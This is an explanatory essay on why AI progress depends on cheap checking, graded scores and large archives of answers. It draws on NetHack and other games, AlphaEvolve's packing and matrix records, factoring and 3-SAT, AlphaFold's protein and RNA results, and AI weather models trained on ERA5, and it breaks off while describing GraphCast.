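AI made little progress on NetHack for years, even though it had a clear score and a fast simulator. In this 1980s computer game, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, carry it out and offer it at an altar. A single death ends the game, and the next game takes place in a new dungeon. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) recounts how agents kept struggling after Meta built a version for training AI. Self-play can't help, because there is no opponent to keep the chance of winning near 50%. A beginner's chance is close to zero, so nearly every game has the same result.

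OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by a language model. In January, Kenny had watched other models struggle even with a carefully hand-built harness, the software that connects a model to a game. Astra wrote its own harness and was allowed to consult the game's source code. Three attempts are very few compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. Astra needed so few because it started with a great deal of knowledge about NetHack and programming, which favours the data explanation.

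Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis point out that the win involved a lucky dungeon and a beginner-friendly character. Their own system, which combines AI agents with automated search, finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of dungeons. Searching through many possible histories of one fixed dungeon is easier than surviving an unfamiliar one with a single life. Even so, Wilson writes that AI has no hope at NetHack without "curiosity" rewards, which give credit for reaching something new. These rewards are another form of partial credit, invented because the real score arrives too late.

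Language models have improved quickly at other long games. In Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the hardest setting, they win up to 20% of runs, according to Chen (2026) in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* GPT-6 Astra also finished the puzzle game Portal, though the game, unlike the real world, froze whenever the model needed to think, according to Notebookcheck. In a 141-hour test of Minecraft, the model got further than any other AI system but then spent several hours farming potatoes after an explosion, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

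The result of a chess game is easy to check, but that does little for a system that hasn't trained on such results. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models, all older than Astra, in more than 800 games. Nine years after AlphaZero, none of them beat an engine set to the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Further training on chess substantially improved a small model, though the results were no easier to check than before.

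A system also has to be able to learn from the feedback it gets. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised. Each model plays ten times, keeps notes, and is scored on how many of 21 objectives it reaches in the better of its last two games. Early models scored about the same however often they played. By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The scoring can't account for the change, but Epoch AI has seen more capable models take better notes.

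Memory made an even larger difference in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own written notes. On the same games, with the same scoring, it scored 98.6% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning. With the fuller memory, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

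Astra did this by working out the rules and using them to plan. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small models of each game, searched them for solutions and compared their predictions with what happened on screen. In effect, it built a simulator from a few observations, whereas MuZero needed millions of frames. ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them far easier to model than most real situations. Some of Astra's skill may also come from practice on other games and puzzles during training, in which case it took more practice than the few attempts on each new game suggest.

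## Search problems with an exact and instant check

A computer can work on packing shapes into a small space or factoring a number without an opponent or a model of the outside world, and it can make and check a guess in a fraction of a second. The effort of playing and judging, which mattered in games, is therefore not a serious obstacle here. Yet AI systems can improve a packing by trying one variation after another, while repeated guessing makes no progress on factoring a large number.

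### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind several recent packing records, writes and improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

1. A person supplies a scoring function and a crude starting program. For a packing, the program outputs the positions of the shapes, and the scorer checks that they don't overlap and measures the container.
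2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to one of the programs. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores the result. Easy tests come first, so faulty programs drop out early.
5. The program and its score go into the database, which favours high scorers but also keeps a variety of approaches for later rounds.

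The language model doesn't change during this process, so AlphaEvolve is a search method. Wei, however, uses one of its problems to illustrate a law about training.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for good constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Early programs tend to make large gains from a random start, and later ones make fine adjustments.

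The check can take much longer when a system makes better proposals, because fewer of them need testing. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from a small language model and needed each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples, and each evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing. A thousand evaluations of 100 hours take 100,000 hours in total, compared with about 333,000 hours for a million evaluations of 20 minutes.

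### Records in packing and matrix multiplication

Before AlphaEvolve, the best solution to Wei's problem of packing 11 unit hexagons into a larger one had an outer side of about 3.943. R&D World attributes it to Maurizio Morandi in 2015. AlphaEvolve reduced the side to 3.931, and in the 12-hexagon version it reduced the side from 4.000 to 3.942. Other systems have since worked on the 11-hexagon problem, and Wizwand's *Hexagon Packing on HEX n=11 (test)* lists their results. The last column follows from the sides, since a hexagon's area grows with the square of its side.

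| Method | Outer side | Share of the area filled |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 3.9434 | 70.7% |
| CodeEvolve | 3.9379 | 70.9% |
| GigaEvo | 3.9327 | 71.1% |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 | 71.2% |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 | 71.4% |

The total improvement is about half a percent of the side length. A check that only tested whether the side length was below 3.93 would have rejected the packings in the first four rows without ranking them.

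A search for faster matrix multiplication has fewer intermediate scores to guide it. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. A score that counted only multiplications would have stayed at 49 for most of the search, so Novikov and colleagues also ran each program from several random starts and scored the share that reached the program's lowest count. A program that reaches 49 from half of its starts then ranks above one that reaches 49 from a tenth of them.

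Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The sample was favourable because the researchers chose fields where a computer can score the answers and excluded tasks that need manual experiments.

Writing a good scorer can take much longer than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Researchers can sometimes search for an object that is easier to score than a theorem. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes searching for "gadgets", finite structures that translate pieces of one problem into pieces of another. Combined with existing mathematics, a better gadget gives a new theorem about how hard a problem is.

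A graded score is also useful to people and to conventional software. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, found by other means. But Ganzhinov also set records in 10 and 14 dimensions, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*. The software company FICO reports that its conventional optimisation solver beat AlphaEvolve on some of the same problems. FICO sells the solver, but anyone can check a claim of this kind by measuring the solution. These problems may suit search in general more than AI in particular.

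### What a wrong factor reveals

Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, uses factoring to argue that easy checking isn't enough. Multiplying the proposed factors shows at once whether they are right, but not how wrong they are, so a system can't compare two failures and learn from the better one, as it can in games and programming. Keles concludes that AI depends on "verifiable progress" rather than on verifiability alone.

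The number 8,399 is 37 × 227. The natural way to check a guessed factor is to divide 8,399 by it and see whether the remainder is zero.

| Guess | Remainder | Distance from the factor 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 24 |
| 19 | 1 | 18 |
| 35 | 34 | 2 |
| 36 | 11 | 1 |
| 37 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by remainder, 13 looks almost right and 35 looks as bad as possible, because its remainder, 34, is the largest that division by 35 can leave. A system that favoured small remainders would move away from the answer. In the hexagon problem, however, a packing with a side of 3.938 is better than one with 3.943, and moving a few hexagons slightly often improves it further.

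Wei's list of properties accounts for most of this objection. Factoring has an objective answer and a check that is fast, scalable and free of noise, but it lacks a continuous reward that ranks wrong answers by quality. The five-property version of the law therefore predicts that packing will be easier than factoring. Keles's argument does count against the shorter version, that AI will solve anything easy to verify.

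The remainder is still a numerical score that ranks guesses, but better scores don't tend to lead towards the solution. Whether they do depends on the problem as well as on the check. Packing can have the same defect, because sometimes every small movement makes a packing worse even though a completely different arrangement would beat it. The size of the outer hexagon is still a useful score, but measuring it doesn't show whether a smaller hexagon is possible. Packing therefore has no simple test for being finished, whereas factoring has a perfect one.

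Keles goes too far in suggesting that nobody has found a method essentially better than brute force. Testing every possible divisor of an 896-bit number could take about 10¹³⁵ divisions. In September 2026 Stephen Weis factored a number of that size in ten days, after using Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took about 30 GPU-years. Finishing that in ten days implies that about 1,100 processors were working at once. The best methods collect and combine many smaller facts about the number instead of guessing factors one by one, so they can make measurable progress before any factor appears.

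### Satisfiability and the class NP

Satisfiability is a logic puzzle with an equally simple check. In 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and a formula is a list of clauses with three options each, such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find whether some choice of values makes at least one option true in every clause. Suppose a formula has that clause and two others, "not A or C or D" and "not B or not C or not D". Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies all three, whatever the value of D. Checking a set of values takes one pass through the formula, but 100 variables allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations.

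3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows whether a computer can also solve every such problem in polynomial time, which is the question of P versus NP. If it can't, some problems are hard to solve in general even though their answers are easy to check.

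A fast method for 3-SAT would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives this as one reason to believe that no such method exists, and the many failed attempts to find one as another. The post presents neither as a proof.

Unlike factoring, 3-SAT has an obvious form of partial credit, the number of satisfied clauses. Random values satisfy seven-eighths of them on average, or 350 of 400. But values that satisfy 399 may still be far from any solution, and changing one variable to repair the last clause may break several others. This score is much more useful for some formulas than for others.

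Conventional programs quickly solve many large satisfiability formulas from practical applications, but the same programs take exponentially long on others. Checking a proposed solution takes a single pass through the clauses either way. This is a cleaner comparison than packing against factoring because the problem, the verifier and the software stay the same, and only the structure of the formula changes.

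### Training on instances and discovering algorithms

A *learned solver* for satisfiability is a model trained on many formulas. It could learn to propose values for the variables, or to choose which variable a conventional solver tries next. With 40 variables and only one solution, a random guess succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so training would probably have to begin with easier formulas. The model might learn patterns these formulas share, but solving a million of them wouldn't guarantee that it could solve an unfamiliar kind.

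AI made its greatest advance on satisfiability by discovering an algorithm, which is a different task from finding values that satisfy one formula. The answer is a procedure and a proof that it works on every formula within a stated time. Checking one proposed set of values takes almost no effort, but it does little to verify such a proof.

Between 1985 and 2018, researchers cut the best proven time for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables from about 2^(0.694*n*) steps to about 2^(0.386*n*). For 100 variables, that is a drop from about 8 × 10²⁰ steps to 4 × 10¹¹. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this kind of improvement has a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

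An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time, apart from a less important factor, as

2^(O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)).

The O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. The fraction shrinks very slowly, from 1 at 2¹⁶ variables to 0.5 at 2²⁵⁶ with base-2 logarithms. The algorithm also counts the solutions. OpenAI supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

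Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), at about the same time. The paper states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. People then helped improve the presentation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

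OpenAI's algorithm doesn't make any real formula easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version that reaches the stated bound still tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. P versus NP also remains open, since the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

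The result bears on the verifier's law because it is evidence against the idea that AI needs partial credit from the problem it is solving. A proof checker gives no partial credit, since it only accepts or rejects a finished proof, and 14 million tokens is a small search compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games. The model may have judged its own intermediate steps, and its earlier training probably included many proofs that a program could check. If so, easy checking still mattered, but through what the model learned from other problems.

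Matrix multiplication supports the same conclusion. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, applied repeatedly to larger matrices, has a running time of about *n*^2.79 for matrices with *n* rows, compared with *n*^2.81 for Strassen's method. Theorists had already reached an exponent of about 2.37 with methods too cumbersome for practical use. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that any exponent above 2.25 is possible. OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received in that project, according to the post, even though a proof of any of the others would have been just as checkable.

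AI has also improved methods for factoring. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found one way to make forging signatures cheaper and another to do the same for factoring keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Claims on social media that AI had broken RSA altogether were false, as Martin (2026) reported on 1 December in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The full extent of AI's progress in cryptography isn't public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency to move to newer encryption.

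These findings weaken the factoring objection without refuting it. A wrong factor is still useless as feedback, but a factoring method can require 5% or 50% less computation than the previous one, and researchers can measure or estimate the reduction. A system that improves algorithms can therefore get plenty of partial credit on a problem where a system that guesses answers gets none.

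## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the task is to predict the positions of its atoms from the order of the amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that largely solved this task for single proteins. A computer can measure a packing of hexagons in a fraction of a second, but checking a new protein prediction can mean determining the structure by experiment, which the paper estimates takes months to years. Progress was slow for more than twenty years, as we would expect if the time a new check takes decided where AI advances.

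### CASP and its scores

Researchers compare their methods in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind competition that has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to finish or publish, and the organisers release only the amino acid sequences. Participants usually have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The laboratories keep their results confidential until the deadline, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. Before CASP, researchers mostly tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this risks biasing predictions towards the known results, even when researchers are careful.

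The main score is GDT_TS, the Global Distance Test total score, which assessors have used since 1998 (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016, *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*). A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and compares the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, then averages the four percentages (*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

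Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction puts 50 of their alpha-carbon atoms within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 70 within 2, 90 within 4 and all 100 within 8. Its GDT score is (50 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 77.5. A prediction that gets half the chain exactly right and puts the other half more than 8 ångströms away scores 50. Because GDT gives partial credit, researchers could rank failed attempts from the early years of the competition.

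Easy checking wasn't enough for fast progress. From the mid-1990s to 2016, accuracy improved slowly, mainly on moderately difficult proteins, while the hardest ones stayed out of reach, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. DeepMind entered the CASP competition in 2018 with the first AlphaFold. CASP ranks groups by adding up how many standard deviations they score above the average entry on each target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold's total was 52.8 on proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures, compared with 36.6 for the next group. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a completely different model, scored 244.0 in the overall ranking and the runner-up scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

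These totals measure a lead over rivals, so the quality of the predictions has to be judged from distances. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, reports that the median GDT of the best predictions passed 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and barely rose in 2024. The organisers think most predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as experimental accuracy allows. For three targets in 2024, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest improvements to the laboratory's structure.

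### An archive of expensive answers

The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to *Protein Data Bank*. That total includes many repeats and close variants, and Jumper and colleagues counted about 100,000 unique proteins in 2021. AlphaFold 2 trained on structures released by the end of April 2018.

These stored labels were expensive to produce. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives a cost of about $70,000 per structure with high-throughput methods, and estimates that redoing the nearly 90,000 structures then in the archive might cost $1–10 billion. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* later put the replacement cost of the whole archive at more than $13 billion. According to *Structural biology data archiving*, keeping a structure available indefinitely costs about 1% as much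 as determining it.

Training used each structure many times. The main stage of AlphaFold 2's training went through about 10 million examples, and in the final version about a quarter came from the archive. This gave about 2.5 million comparisons with a laboratory result, or at least 25 per unique protein on average. At $70,000 each, 2.5 million new experiments would have cost $175 billion. The laboratories had in effect paid for the checking decades in advance, without knowing that anyone would use it this way.

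A stored structure also gives a model more to learn from than a verdict of right or wrong, because it contains the correct position of every atom the laboratory could measure. AlphaFold 2's success therefore fits the data explanation and verifier's law equally well, but it counts against the simulator explanation. Researchers had long tried to simulate the physics of folding, but Jumper and colleagues note that the computations were intractable even for proteins of moderate size.

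### How AlphaFold 2 used evolution and its own predictions

Evolution left a second record, which is much cheaper to read. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit. Positions that tend to change together across species are therefore probably close together in space. AlphaFold 2 uses these clues in the following steps:

1. It searches sequence databases for relatives of the protein and lines them up. One of the databases covered 2.2 billion sequences, few of which have a known structure.
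2. A neural network builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related and refines it in 48 blocks of calculation, using the aligned sequences. Part of the network works on groups of three, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
3. A second part of the network gives every amino acid a position and an orientation. All of them start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into a structure. The result then goes back through the whole network for further correction.
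4. In training, a program measures how far the predicted atoms are from the measured ones, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the distances.
5. The network also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid.

DeepMind used these estimates to make more training data. A first network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the researchers kept a subset of high-confidence predictions. They then trained the same design again from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. They gave the second network cropped chains and fewer related sequences, so it couldn't easily reproduce the first one's predictions. Jumper and colleagues report that this improved accuracy considerably, although the design was already highly accurate when trained on the archive alone.

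The confidence score, which the network learned from the stored labels, is a quick way to check a prediction. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, its correlation with true accuracy was 0.76. Generally capable models can't automatically judge their own predictions this well. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on protein structure prediction. They did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases and much worse when they couldn't, and they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

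AlphaFold 2 also does much worse when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond about 100 adds little. When DeepMind reran it on the proteins from the 2020 competition without two of its large sequence collections, the mean GDT fell by 6.1 points. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs related sequences to find the rough shape but can refine it without them.

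### RNA as a natural experiment

RNA is a chain molecule that carries genetic messages and does many other jobs in cells. Like proteins, it folds, and laboratories determine its structure with the same methods. CASP has had a separate category for RNA since 2022.

| | Single proteins | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory methods | X-ray crystallography, electron microscopy, magnetic resonance | the same |
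| In CASP since | 1994 | 2022 |
| Groups taking part in 2026 | 99 | 103 |
| Known structures to learn from | about 100,000 unique proteins by 2021 | far fewer |
| Best predictions in 2024 | median GDT above 90 | poor, unless a similar structure was known |

The numbers of groups from CASP (2026) show that RNA does not lack interest now. It may have received less attention in the past, since protein researchers had a 28-year start in this competition, although RNA has had its own blind contest, RNA-Puzzles, for over a decade.

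In the 2022 round, CASP15, human experts predicted RNA structures better than deep learning did. The experts' most striking successes were on four artificial nanostructures, where they could guess from the sequence what the designers had intended. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, evaluated the larger 2024 round, which had 65 groups and 42 targets. They scored each prediction's similarity to the experimental structure from 0 to 1, with 0.45 marking the right overall fold. At least one group got the fold right for 21 of 36 single-molecule targets, but only two of those 21 lacked a template, meaning a known structure similar enough to build on. No prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA structure scored above 0.8.

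To measure progress, Kretsch and colleagues compared the best prediction for each RNA with the best template available at the time. Without the four artificial structures, the average gain over the template was 0.027 in earlier contests and 0.060 in 2024, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Automated systems did improve, from worse than the best template on average in earlier contests to slightly better in 2024.

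AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, extended the approach to RNA. This allows a closer comparison with proteins, because the company, the general method and the competition were similar to those behind the protein result. Twelve groups still did better than AlphaFold 3's public server on single nucleic acids.

Floppiness and poor measurement can't explain most of the gap between RNA and protein prediction. If RNA were too floppy to have a single right structure, or if laboratories measured it too imprecisely, two laboratories working on the same RNA would tend to get different structures. Kretsch and colleagues compared RNA structures that two laboratories had solved independently. Where the measurements were reasonably sharp, the two structures agreed at between 0.8 and 1.0. For some of the competition's own targets the agreement was above 0.95, but the predictions stayed below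 0.8.

RNA could still be harder to learn. It has four kinds of building block, while proteins have twenty, so each position in a related sequence can carry at most 2 bits of information, compared with 4.3 for a protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues accept that RNA's different internal contacts may make the problem harder, but they think the shortage of known structures is more likely to be the main cause. This is an expert judgement, since nobody can add structures while holding the chemistry fixed. It is consistent with predictors' existing success at the simpler task of identifying which bases form ordinary pairs, with or without a template.

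Related sequences matter for RNA as well. Four of the 2024 targets belonged to ROOL, an RNA family with no known structure. A standard search found 551 related sequences for one of them, and the best prediction scored 0.376. For another, it found 43, and the best score was 0.284. Neither score reached the threshold for a correct fold, so having more related sequences helped but did not make up for the missing templates. OLE, another RNA without a template, also had many related sequences, and the groups did predict its overall fold.

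More effort alone has not closed the gap since. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* describes a Kaggle contest with over 1,700 teams and 43 unreleased structures. The top three entries only matched the winners of CASP's 2024 round, and the best strategy searched for templates without deep learning. In the call for its 2026 round, CASP (2026) still describes both deep learning and older methods as failing badly on RNA when no similar structure is known.

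Newer systems are designed to work with less data. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that RNAbpFlow found the correct structure for 12 of 14 RNAs in a blind test, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3. It needs only the RNA's own sequence and base pairs, not related sequences, though systems that use evolutionary data keep some advantage on larger RNAs. Another approach is to compute the missing labels. Zhou (2026), in *中国科研团队发布开源核糖核酸序列基础模型*, describes structRFM, which was trained on about 21 million RNA sequences with program-predicted base pairs and improved predictions of three-dimensional structure. If such gains hold for large RNAs without templates, better methods can partly replace an archive.

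The 2026 round set 35 RNA targets. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several protein categories, including immune complexes. The article gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the field as a whole has improved.

### Antibodies and new drugs

Proteins themselves are harder to predict where the two records contain little data. An antibody is a protein that the immune system makes to bind a particular target, called its antigen. The body can produce a new antibody within weeks, so antibody and antigen have no long shared history of matching mutations, and each new pairing needs its own experiment. In the 2024 round of CASP, predictions were poor for three of eight antibody-antigen complexes. *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antibody and nanobody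 docking* found that AlphaFold 3 failed in 65% of cases with a single attempt at each.

This gap has narrowed quickly. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* compares newer systems on 172 places where an antibody meets its target. AlphaFold 3's published success rate was 47.9%, while ESMFold2 reached 71.1% and OpenDDE 76.1%. Tamarind Bio offers these models to customers, but it says it was sceptical at first and ran them all on identical inputs. Laboratory checks of antibody complexes didn't become cheap in those two years, so most of the gain probably came from better methods and more computing.

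Predictions for drug molecules show more directly how distance from the archive affects accuracy. One benchmark groups protein–drug pairs by how closely they resemble known structures. The archive helps least with the least similar pairs. According to Clinical Laboratory International, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 23.3% of those pairs, and a 2026 system from Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, succeeded on 50%.

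### Dividing the credit

Every group in the 2020 competition could use the same archive, public sequences and scoring. AlphaFold 2's error was still about a third of the runner-up's, so the difference has to come from its method and DeepMind's resources, which are hard to separate. The main training run used 128 processor cores for about 11 days. That is modest next to the 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's games, but it leaves out salaries and failed designs. Other groups caught up once DeepMind had published the method, so money probably mattered more for finding the method than for using it. By 2024 an entry called Yang-Server predicted single proteins slightly better than AlphaFold 3, largely through a more careful search for related sequences.

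The competition's contribution is the hardest to estimate. According to CASP, it supplied about 1,300 targets in sixteen rounds, far too few to train on. It had run for 24 years before the first AlphaFold entered. It provided a score that nobody could tune a method to in advance and gave rival groups a reason to work on the same problem. Without it, DeepMind could still have trained AlphaFold 2 but might not have chosen the problem, and other scientists would have had less reason to believe the result.

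The archive of known protein structures seems the hardest to do without. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023), a commentary on a medical prize for AlphaFold, first credits decades of laboratory structures and earlier statistical methods, and then DeepMind's neural networks. Work on RNA supports that order. It had DeepMind's money, a similar method and the same competition, but it had fewer structures to learn from and achieved much less.

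How well the verifier's law fits here depends on how the cost of checking is measured. Determining a new structure in the laboratory is slow and expensive for both proteins and RNA, so that cost can't explain why prediction succeeded for proteins and lagged for RNA. The number of structures that laboratories had already determined and shared, which predictions could be checked against, explains the difference better. But as with any large answer key, that number also measures the amount of training data.

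## Weather forecasting

The effects of easy checking and plentiful data are easier to separate in weather forecasting than with proteins, because meteorologists were scoring forecasts more than a century before AI became good at making them. Anyone can judge a forecast by waiting a few days. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Service scored his own tornado forecasts and counted 96.6% as correct. A critic soon pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Meteorologists have since developed much better scores, which weather services use every day. Physical models forecast the weather by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, usually on a supercomputer. AI models, which learn from past weather, began to match the best physical models only in about 2022.

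### What changed before 2022

The most important new ingredient was probably ERA5, an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. It comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physical model is usually the most accurate in the world. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, and ERA5 fills them by combining their observations with a physical model. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, describe the process, which works in 12-hour windows:

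1. The physical model starts from the previous estimate of the atmosphere and makes a short forecast.
2. A program compares this forecast with the observations from the same 12 hours. There were about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and 24 million by 2019.
3. The program adjusts the estimate to fit both the forecast and the observations, allowing for the likely errors in each.
4. The adjusted estimate goes into the archive and becomes the starting point for the next window.

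The archive therefore has a value for every hour and every square of a 31-kilometre grid, including places where nobody took a measurement. These values come partly from a simulator, and some are wrong. Christensen and colleagues found that on about 7% of days, ERA5's temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands at 9 a.m. local time were roughly 5°C too warm, because the program had used observations from the wrong time of day. GraphCast, an AI model trained on ERA5, mostly did not learn to reproduce these errors, probably because nothing in the preceding weather predicted them. The errors made its forecasts for the region only slightly worse.

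ERA5 alone wasn't enough to produce good learned models. *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, 2023) recounts that ECMWF researchers tried learning from it in 2018, on a grid of about 500 kilometres. In 2020, WeatherBench gave outsiders a ready-made data set and common scores. For the next two years, learned models still only matched a very coarse physical model, and ECMWF concluded that they weren't a wise investment. *FourCastNet* (2022), which presented a model from the chip company NVIDIA, noted that earlier models had trained on data too coarse to show hurricanes properly.

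Faster graphics processors made finer grids practical, but the first good results didn't need many of them. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) lists the hardware used to train each model. In early 2022 Ryan Keisler trained a model in five and a half days on a single processor, and on some measures it was comparable to physical models then in daily use. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, later beat ECMWF's model on standard scores after training for 16 days on 192 processors, about 560 times as much processor time, though its chips were of an older type. Keisler used an archive that was already available, so much of the delay between 2018 and 2022 was probably a wait for better network designs and greater interest.

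The interest came largely from technology companies. Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* and report that many of the companies' teams had no meteorologist. Private companies had rarely been able to run global physical models because they need so much computing. ECMWF's model takes about 50 minutes on 8,192 processor cores to produce one 15-day forecast. With ERA5, a company could build a forecasting model without first building a physical one. The attention explanation therefore fits the timing well, but much of that attention depended on the ERA5 archive.

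### How GraphCast makes a forecast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a Google DeepMind model that learns to predict the weather six hours ahead. It divides the world into a grid of about a million points and keeps 227 numbers for each, such as temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere. One snapshot of the weather is thus about 236 million numbers. Training works as follows:

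1. The network takes in two snapshots, one for the present and one from six hours earlier.
2. It condenses them onto a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. Short links join neighbouring points and longer ones join distant points, and the network passes information along the links in 16 rounds.
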